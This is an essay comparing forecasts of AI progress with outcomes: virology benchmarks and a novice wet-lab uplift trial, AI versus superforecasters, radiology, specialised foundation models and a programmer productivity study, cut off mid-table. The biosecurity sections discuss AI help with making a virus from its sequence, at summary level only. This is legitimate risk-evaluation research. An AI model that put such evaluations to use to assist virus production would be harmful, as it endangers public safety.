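The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures the ability to work out what has gone wrong in a virology experiment and how to fix it. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety released it in 2025. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the answer must identify all the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on questions matched to each one's expertise.

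This way of scoring exaggerates differences in knowledge. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability *a*, independently of the others, the chance of getting all *n* right is *a*ⁿ. With five statements, someone who is right 74% of the time will score 22%, and someone who is right 85% of the time will score 44%. A fairly small improvement in a model can therefore double its score, which may be one reason such scores are hard to predict.

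In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute. The median respondent expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on the VCT until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that o3 had matched such a team by April 2025, only months after the survey (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*).

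The respondents were wrong by more than five years, partly because they misjudged what models could already do. Publicly available models had been outperforming expert virologists on the test for many months before its developers could confirm it. The superforecasters in the survey also expected models not to reach the threshold until about 2030, so specialists' views of their own field cannot fully explain the error.

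The survey also asked how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team on the test by early 2026. The median was almost the same, 1.25%, if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, which should be far more dangerous than a high test score. With so few respondents, the small difference between the two medians means little, but the specialists apparently took success on the test as a sign that AI could also help people in practice. They thought that safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders would lower the 1.25% to 0.4%.

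### A trial with 153 beginners

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site directly tested whether AI could help beginners do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer. In this trial, half the participants could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading language models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off.

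Participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on tasks that represent the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a relatively safe virus that cannot replicate on its own. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results. The main measure, registered in advance, was how many participants completed all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

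| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. A change in one or two participants' results could have reversed the order, so this is not evidence that AI made people worse at the tasks. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

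Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. People who had it got further at 21 of 22 recorded steps and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. In an unplanned analysis combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large effect of mid-2025 models on beginners, but its results are consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

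### Who overestimated what

Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts for the three core tasks. The last column of the table gives the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

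| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. Everyone, including the superforecasters, forecast too high a success rate for the AI group. If the true rate had been 16%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about 0.4%. The trial's planners had done no better, since they chose its size on the assumption that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it.

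The ranking of the groups is less certain than it looks. Parry and colleagues found the clearest difference between the virologists and everyone else in the forecasts for the AI group, with a *p*-value of 0.065, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The *p*-value for the comparison of superforecasters with all the specialists was 0.239. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the answers, the order of the three groups stayed the same more than 75% of the time. Superforecasters probably predicted this trial better than virologists, but a single trial with 17 virologists can't show that they usually would.

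The virologists' main mistake was also to overrate the beginners. They expected 30% of them to succeed with only the internet, more than four times the actual rate. Perhaps people who do this work every day forget how hard it is to learn. The virologists' median forecasts with and without AI imply that AI would make success about 1.3 times as likely, close to the trial's combined estimate of 1.4. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. A ratio of medians is only a rough guide to what individual forecasters believed, and the trial's estimate is very uncertain. Still, the evidence that virologists overrated beginners is much stronger than the evidence that they overrated AI.

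People can also easily overestimate how many will complete a sequence of tasks. For 40% of people to complete three equally hard and independent tasks, about 74% must succeed at each, since 0.74³ is about 0.4. Close to that share of the participants with AI succeeded at growing cells, but fewer than one in five succeeded at either of the other core tasks.

### Missing skills or wrong advice?

The usual explanation for the gap between the test and the trial is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing or watching and find hard to put into words. Active Site compares the gap to the difference between memorising a driver's manual and driving. A text may explain how to avoid contaminating a sample, but a beginner may need to see someone do it. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Between the second week and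 the last, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The VCT also doesn't test how well beginners can use a model. Experts write its questions in technical language, and they know which details matter and can often spot a bad answer. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice when the model is wrong. In the trial, 40% of participants with AI never gave it a photograph of their work, although an image might have helped it find the problem. But participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did no better at growing cells.

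Zhang and colleagues' study helps separate these explanations because its participants worked only on written and computer tasks. They were beginners, like Active Site's participants, and used models from about the same time, including o3. With AI they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. So these models could help beginners a great deal with work done on a computer. But the models often scored higher alone than when beginners used them, so some of the models' ability was lost even without any laboratory work.

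The tacit-knowledge explanation became weaker in November 2026, when researchers from SecureBio and RAND, a policy research organisation, published a closer analysis of the trial's records. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the DNA task. Before assembling anything, participants had to choose the right pieces and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, which seemed to show that the rest lacked practical skill.

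But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that, in their final attempt, only 29 people had used a combination and method that could have worked. The success rate for the practical part might therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The models had often given wrong advice in the conversations, but some of the people they misled might have failed at the practical work anyway, so 41% is a generous estimate.

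The trial's planners had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor, but more than half of the beginners managed it without AI or a mentor. A lack of tacit knowledge may still explain much of the failure to produce the virus, but it was a smaller obstacle in some tasks than many biologists had thought. In the DNA task, mid-2025 models weren't good enough at the part that should have suited them best.

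### How the risk estimates changed

Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, this time defined as one that kills at least 100,000 people or causes $1 trillion in damage. The definition includes accidental releases from laboratories. The median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more.

By then o3 had matched the top virology team, the condition under which the median specialist in the earlier survey had put the risk at 1.5%. The two surveys had different respondents, and the earlier forecast was for a result in early 2026, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. But the new group did not treat the test result as a reason to put the risk as high as 1.5%, which is a reason for caution in basing policy on experts' conditional forecasts.

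Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after seeing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems reasonable because the trial covered only beginners and the models of one summer, and trained people or accidents could also cause an outbreak. The estimates also moved closer together, perhaps because respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results.

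If a repeat of the study found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the respondents' median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. They did not expect such results soon, and their median forecast for a repeat with updated models was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

### Newer models

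The UK's AI Security Institute reached a more worrying conclusion than Active Site. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. It also found that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The first finding fits the large gains on other written work. The second is evidence that AI helps only if novices without it usually fail, and in Active Site's results for growing cells, novices without AI sometimes did well.

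Models have continued to improve at written virology tasks. Anthropic ran a trial in which people wrote virology protocols with the help of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. According to Section 2 of a published summary of the company's evaluations, average scores ranged from 0.27 out of 1 for people without AI to 0.68 for those using the model as an agent. Plans written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for plans written with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 57% on the VCT, about 14 percentage points more than o3 a year earlier. In a later account of its safeguards, Anthropic said that its Fable 5 model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

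None of this shows how much newer models help in the laboratory. Even the better plans in Anthropic's trial contained several critical failures on average, and a single one can ruin an experiment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still described the evidence on laboratory work as mixed, with clearer benefits for digital analysis. It suggested that experts are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than basic skills they lacked. The Active Site trial did not test experts, who might be better at recognising wrong advice.

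Some developers are trying to make written tests more like laboratory work. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that existing tests often use images and charts selected for scientific papers, while real experiments can fail or produce ambiguous images. Such a test could measure more of the skills that laboratory work requires, but it would not show whether a beginner can follow the model's advice.

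Only another trial could show that, and trials are slow. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reports that a team of four took more than a year to run the 2025 trial, and four new leading models came out while it was under way. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT. METR recommends a new trial about every six months to check whether test scores are still a good guide to practical ability.

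The forecast of 7% for a 2026 repeat may be too low. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and cope better with badly worded questions. If all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for the DNA task had received good advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the group's 77 members would have completed the task instead of 12. If the share who completed all three core tasks had also doubled, it would have reached about 10%. Three-quarters of the forecasters thought the most likely result was 7.5% or lower.

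Three-quarters of them predicted 7.5% or less. The calculation is optimistic, because people who needed the better advice might also have been worse at the practical work. A repeat with the same number of people might not settle the matter either, since 7% of 77 people is about five and 10% is about eight.

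## Forecasting itself

The superforecasters in earlier cases were mostly judging other people's fields. But forecasting is their own specialty, and AI systems now compete with them at it. Their predictions about this competition are a good test of the thesis, because superforecasters have long practice in stating probabilities and then checking how often they were right. If that practice keeps people from underestimating AI, it should do so in their own field.

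### Two contests between people and AI

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which gives AI systems 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe it in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, published in October 2025. A program generates half of the questions from databases, such as whether riots in the Philippines will become more frequent. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One asked whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Nobody knows the answers when the questions are posed, so no model can have memorised them.

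Superforecasters answered a set of these questions once, in July 2024. Later models have answered different ones, which may be easier or harder, so the Institute adjusts every Brier score for difficulty. On a market question, before rescaling, the adjusted score is

(*p* − *o*)² − (*m* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast, *m* is the market price on the day forecasts were due, and *o* is the outcome, 1 or 0. A negative score means that the forecaster did better than the market. Database questions have no price, so the Institute estimates their difficulty from how other forecasters did.

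Metaculus puts people and AI on the same questions at the same time. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots (AI systems that submit forecasts automatically) answered 297 questions, some of which asked for a number or a choice among several outcomes. Ten of the site's best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answered 99 of them, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It then combined the Pros' forecasts into one, did the same for the ten best bots, and compared the two. On a yes-or-no question the bots' score is

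100 × ln(*b* / *h*)

where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. If the Pros gave it 80% and the bots 60%, the bots score about −29.

### How to build an AI forecaster

Most AI forecasters are general language models inside a program, or "scaffold", that leads them through a long research process (Alexander 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). Cassi AI's system, a typical example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning before giving a final probability.

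The scaffold makes a large difference. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's results, found that the five best systems in one tournament beat the same kind of model without a scaffold by 5 to 11 points per question. The underlying models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold added about as much as nine months of model improvement.

Combining forecasts helps because some errors cancel out. In spring 2026, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Adding weaker bots eventually makes the result worse. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

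Builders can also correct a model that is habitually too cautious or too confident. They take its answers to past questions, find the values of *a* and *b* that would have made them most accurate, and use these to turn each new probability *p* into a corrected one, *p*′:

ln(*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)) = *a* ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *b*

With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, for example, an underconfident forecast of 70% becomes 78%. On Metaculus's yes-or-no questions, this correction improved the bots' Brier scores by 0.016. Setting two parameters can therefore give a model some of the calibration that people acquire through years of practice.

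### What forecasters expected

| When | Who | When AI would match or beat top human forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Nate Silver | In 10 to 15 years or more |
| July 2025 | Tyler Cowen | In 1 to 2 years |
| October 2025 | Bastani and colleagues, straight-line projection | November 2026 |
| February 2026 | Median superforecaster | 2028 |
| February 2026 | Median expert on the Institute's AI panel | 2030 |
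| February 2026 | Median member of the public | 2033 |

Silver, best known for forecasting American elections, first gave his estimate in 2024 and repeated it a year later to the economist Cowen on the podcast Conversations with Tyler. AI had just won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, but Silver thought forecasting was very different because the world keeps changing while a forecaster studies it. He pointed out that language models were still very bad at poker, where players must adapt to each other quickly. Cowen replied that superforecasters are "not Einsteins" and succeed through good methods and discipline.

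Cowen also guessed that if five superforecasters wrote a five-page prompt for GPT-5, the model would already forecast as well as they did. This was probably too optimistic. In spring 2026 Metaculus entered its own simple bots, which gave GPT-5.1 and other models a news summary and a standard prompt, and none finished in the top ten. But their prompt was much shorter than the one Cowen had in mind.

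The straight-line projection came from ForecastBench. The best model, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better), and the leading models were improving by about 0.016 a year. The fitted line reached the superforecasters' score in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. Bastani and colleagues warned that progress might slow near the top. They also found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied the market prices it was shown; its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

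Four months later, the Institute published the panel's forecasts and described superforecasters as the "most bullish" group. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Many of those who expected AI to pass the benchmark early had also said that this would not mean much. The human scores dated from 2024, many questions favoured whoever could process the most data, and one of the many AI entries might win by luck.

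The objection is fair, since a person can expect AI to pass a test soon and still think little of the test. But it does not excuse the forecast, because the reasons Good Judgment listed all favored an early AI win, yet the median superforecaster chose a date more than a year later than the published trend line. Others had doubted that AI was so close, including one superforecaster who wrote that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard".

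In July 2025, Robert de Neufville, who writes a newsletter about forecasting, argued that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026, when he published *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he thought the models were close. He still believes his earlier claim was probably true when he made it, and Metaculus's results from that time support him.

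De Neufville used to think forecasting depended more on subjective judgement, which language models lack. He now thinks people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, while an AI system can do in half an hour what would take him a week. One system read election results in Amharic to answer one question about Ethiopia. De Neufville works with the company that built it, so he now has an interest in the technology's success.

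### The results of 2026

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The superforecasters' median still ranked first, but if Cassi's system were equally accurate, a lead at least that large would appear by chance about 41% of the time.

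AI matched superforecasters on database questions in May. Market questions were thought to be harder for AI because more of them concern one-off events. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out that the best AI system's Brier score on market questions was about 50% higher (worse) than the superforecasters'. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on these questions.

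Metaculus's results changed even more abruptly.

| Season | Bots' score against Pros | Statistically clear human win? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the Pros did. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3%. The Pros' summer lead had a *p*-value of 0.935, so it is not evidence that they were better, but it does not prove that the two teams were equal either. Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

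If these results count, Silver's estimate was at least eight years too long. He gave no rule for settling the question and said the answer depended on how competitive the exercise was, so he could reject ForecastBench as too easy. The Metaculus comparison is harder to dismiss. Cowen's range began in July 2026, the month of the Institute's report. Toby Shevlane, who builds AI forecasters at Mantic, was also right. He told de Neufville in November 2025 that within a few months such systems would no longer be clearly worse than human professionals.

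The median superforecaster's date of 2028 looks at least a year late, although matching a benchmark isn't quite the same as beating it. The panel's experts predicted a later date, and the public a later one still, so knowing how to forecast seems to have helped on this question.

### Why the two comparisons can differ

ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, and on half of them it helps to look up past values and work out how often something happens. AI can do this faster and more thoroughly than people. Some market questions are similar, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites one on whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Metaculus's questions are more varied, and the bots' results differed by type. In spring, they beat the Pros on numeric questions but lost on multiple-choice questions, though there were only 21 of the first kind and nine of the second.

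Metaculus also gets new human forecasts each season, from Pros who can use the latest AI tools. ForecastBench was still using forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024, largely alone and with little chance to update them. Good Judgment cites experiments in which teams did better than individuals, so ForecastBench probably understates what superforecasters can do. But it compares each AI system with a group's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than most of the group's members.

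That median is based on few market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counted 57 with known answers, and they carry as much weight in the superforecasters' overall score as 521 database questions. A different set could therefore change the human lead or deficit considerably.

Good Judgment also suspected that the leading AI systems were just repeating market prices. Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts, nearly all from AI, and found that 442 were clearly less accurate than the market. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters had reasonably good evidence of beating it, by 0.022 and 0.017 on the adjusted Brier score. Copying the price could at best match the market, so it cannot explain Cassi's result. Luck may explain part of it, since Cassi was singled out for coming top of a long list. The superforecasters had also seen market prices, and some referred to them in their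 reasoning.

Neither contest covers everything forecasters do. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, among the abilities researchers still need to test.

### How good was the trend line?

The projected date of November 2026 was about four months later than the Institute's report of parity, but the error was well within the projection's range of uncertainty. Bastani and colleagues had also fitted separate lines to the two kinds of question. The line for database questions projected parity in June 2026, and AI reached it in May. The line for market questions projected parity in March, about three months too early.

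Some of this success may be luck. The line tracked models with basic prompts and no access to news, while the systems that reached parity had search tools and elaborate scaffolds. Metaculus separately projected that simple bots would not beat the Pros until around June 2027.

A trend line through the bots' first four Metaculus scores would have failed badly. The scores were getting worse by about 3.5 points a quarter, and a straight line through them reaches about −30 by early 2026, when the bots scored −1.25. Those early scores were too uncertain to support any trend, but someone who followed only Metaculus in mid-2025 had some reason to doubt Cowen. The ForecastBench line used two years of model releases and far more questions, and it gave a better forecast than Silver or the median superforecaster.

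## Radiology and other fields where caution proved right

In forecasting and mathematics, most people who expected fast progress came closer to the truth. Radiology is the best-known case where caution proved right. In 2016, a leading AI researcher predicted that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary, but ten years later American hospitals cannot find enough of them.

### Hinton's advice

Radiologists diagnose disease from X-rays, CT scans and other images. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*).

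The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on the stage objected. Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction that AI would read scans better than people was a capability forecast, on a subject Hinton knew well. The advice to stop training radiologists also required an impact forecast, about what hospitals, patients and insurers would do. Since American radiologists often train for five or six years, the advice was in effect a forecast of the job market from about 2021 onwards.

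Radiologists' own forecasts from that time are harder to score. In 2016 the radiologist Saurabh Jha and the cardiologist Eric Topol wrote that radiologists could become "information specialists", which describes a changed job but gives no date for the change. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) traces the phrase through later writing on the profession. For their book *Prediction Machines*, Gans and his co-authors looked at what radiologists do and listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, such as choosing which image to take and overruling the machine. So there is good evidence that an AI researcher overestimated the impact of AI on radiology, but much less evidence that radiologists forecast it well.

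The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade, according to an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota it grew by 55%, to 400 (Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, puts average pay in 2025 at $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, and Quiroz-Gutierrez gives a figure of $571,000. In May 2026 a recruitment site listed 7,469 vacancies, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. The US government expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations (CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*). Hinton has since said that he focused too narrowly on image analysis, and was right about the direction but wrong about the speed (The Decoder's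 *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*).

### How well AI reads scans

His forecast of what the models would be able to do was much more accurate. By 2017 the model CheXNet could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, at least on its test images. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has now cleared more than 700 radiology models, about three-quarters of all medical AI devices. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that image-analysis models were very good at spotting fractures and some chest conditions, but less good with subtle findings and poor images. Eighteen of the studies looked back at existing data or were cross-sectional, and none measured whether patients fared better.

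A radiologist, however, has to notice whatever is on a scan, including things nobody asked about. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested this with difficult cases. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, and the best general-purpose model, GPT-5, diagnosed 30%. Within three months Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 57%, more than radiologists in training. The test's developers had not published a forecast, but they wrote in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that progress was "faster than many of us expected". Even in the field that sceptics like to cite, some specialists seem to have underestimated what AI could do.

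The second version of the test, from 2026, also measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A confident correct answer earns 10 points, a confident wrong answer loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero. On the test's 200 cases, a model that was always confident and right 60% of the time would score 400 out of 2,000. A model that confidently got the same 120 cases right and answered "I don't know" on the rest would score 1,200. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, although the best models nearly matched the radiologists on accuracy alone.

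Some comparisons that seem to favor AI are much less impressive once false positives are counted. *Clinical Performance Tradeoffs of ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) Compared with Radiologist Interpretation* used 100 mammogram readings, including 61 biopsy-confirmed cancers. ChatGPT caught 95% of the cancers and the radiologists caught 82%. But ChatGPT also called 35 of the 39 harmless cases cancer, twice as many as the radiologists did. Its overall accuracy was 62%, only one percentage point higher than answering "cancer" every time.

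Models built for radiology can do far better. *RADAR*, which was trained on more than 400,000 abdominal CT scans and doctors' reports on them, covers 146 kinds of finding. Its developers report that it matches experts, and 26 radiologists became about 10% more sensitive to disease when they used it. Hinton's 2016 forecast was fairly good. By the end of his ten years, AI was better than radiologists at finding many particular abnormalities and close to them on hard cases, though it was worse at recognising its own mistakes.

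### Why hospitals still need radiologists

Most of the approved models answer one question about one type of image, such as whether a chest CT shows a broken rib. A radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. Mousa reports that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of models but only a minority of the scans that American radiologists read. A model's accuracy can also fall by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital whose data it was not trained on, because scanners, patients and record-keeping differ.

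Results in practice can fall far short of results in trials, as happened with an older technology. In the 1990s, software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms helped doctors find more cancers in controlled tests. The FDA approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began to cover it in 2001. By 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of US mammograms. But a study of 43 clinics found that the seven that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies without finding any more cancer. In a 2004 trial, specialists who used such software found barely half of the cancers in a set of films, while those without it found 68%. Many of those who used it seem to have taken the absence of a mark as an all-clear. Medicare stopped paying extra for the software in 2018. Institutions sometimes help a technology spread instead of holding it back, and here a payment of $7 per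 mammogram helped to spread software that didn't work very well.

Today the rules mostly favour radiologists. Medicare and Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) pay for a scan to be read only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone, because one fault could harm thousands of patients. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", but AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* disputes this. If Katz is right, the impact forecast failed largely because of the rules, and changing them could suddenly make it come true.

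Reading scans is also only part of the job. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that staff radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. They spent the rest on supervising scans, talking to other doctors, teaching and similar work. If reading takes up a fraction *f* of the time and AI saves a fraction *s* of that, the same staff can handle more scans by a factor of

1 / (1 − *fs*)

provided the other work grows in step with the scans. With *f* = 0.36, even an AI that did all the reading would raise this to only 1.56. Demand can grow by that much. Between 2000 and 2008, as American hospitals switched from film to digital images and reports came back in half the time, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60%, and Mousa notes that no radiologists lost their jobs. The calculation comes out very differently for radiologists who work remotely and do little but read. With *f* = 0.9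 the factor is 10, and demand is unlikely to keep up with that.

The Jevons paradox, in which making a process cheaper increases its total use, probably explains the growth in demand during the years of digitisation better than the growth during the years of AI. Radiologists' caseload grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, but only about half of American radiologists use AI, and many of the tools cover few conditions. An ageing population needs more scans, and Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026) describes emergency doctors who order scans to save time or to protect themselves from lawsuits. The rise in demand has therefore hidden whatever effect AI had on the number of jobs, and AI may have caused little of the rise.

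Experts still disagree about radiology's future. Beger, Korchi and Agten each wrote a job description for a radiologist in 2035. Korchi expects the profession to grow, Beger expects fewer and better jobs, and Agten expects it to split into a well-paid elite, a group who do procedures by hand and a large, poorly paid group who check AI's work. All three expect AI to take over much of the routine reading.

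### Foundation models that lost to simpler ones

In radiology, the technology was good but had little effect on employment. In some sciences, the foundation models themselves fell short. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025) compared them with ordinary models on more than fifty tasks in genomics, satellite imaging and time series (forecasting a quantity from its past values). The ordinary models trained only on each task's own data, while the foundation models had first trained on up to 100,000 times as much.

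Xu and colleagues used convolutional networks, a standard design that detects local patterns, for genomics and satellite images. A program tuned the settings for each task, such as how wide a stretch of DNA each layer covers. On 18 genomics tasks, the tuned networks averaged 0.761, where 1 is perfect, and the best foundation model averaged 0.725. Without tuning, the same kinds of network scored 0.68 to 0.69, so most of the advantage came from tuning. On satellite images, the tuned networks matched the latest foundation models.

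The result for time series is more embarrassing. Xu and colleagues used autoregression, a method about a century old, which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the previous *k* values:

*x*ₜ = *c* + φ₁*x*ₜ₋₁ + φ₂*x*ₜ₋₂ + … + φₖ*x*ₜ₋ₖ

Earlier researchers had tested a relative of this method and dropped it after poor results, but their version used at most five past steps. Xu and colleagues allowed up to 512, and the method matched or beat every open foundation model they tried, with less than a ten-thousandth of the parameters. Many developers had tested their foundation models only against other foundation models.

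Xu and colleagues tuned their own networks carefully but took the foundation models' genomics scores from an earlier publication, where the models may have been tuned less. That could explain a narrow defeat, but not why such large models failed to win easily, as the first language models of this kind did against older methods. Xu and colleagues also cite a 2023 single-cell study in which a model trained on data from the field itself could do better than one with general pretraining.

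Nobody asked geneticists in advance how well these models would perform, so their caution cannot be checked against results. The evidence would have supported a geneticist who doubted in 2024 that foundation models had transformed the field, but the comparison covers only the models of that year. In medical imaging, the evidence has been changing. *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) notes that earlier foundation models for CT wrote worse reports than the same kind of network trained to detect one disease. But in March 2026, NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026) announced that Merlin, a general model for abdominal CT, had outperformed a series of similar automated tools. Xu and colleagues would ask whether it would also beat a well-tuned ordinary network on each task.

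### Programmers who expected to save time

Programming should be an easy field for language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of code. In a randomised trial at METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large, mature open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. They also offered 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts money for accurate predictions of the result.

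The table includes METR's later measurements and converts each percentage into the time for a job that takes an hour without AI.

| | Change in time with AI | One-hour job |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| AI researchers' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
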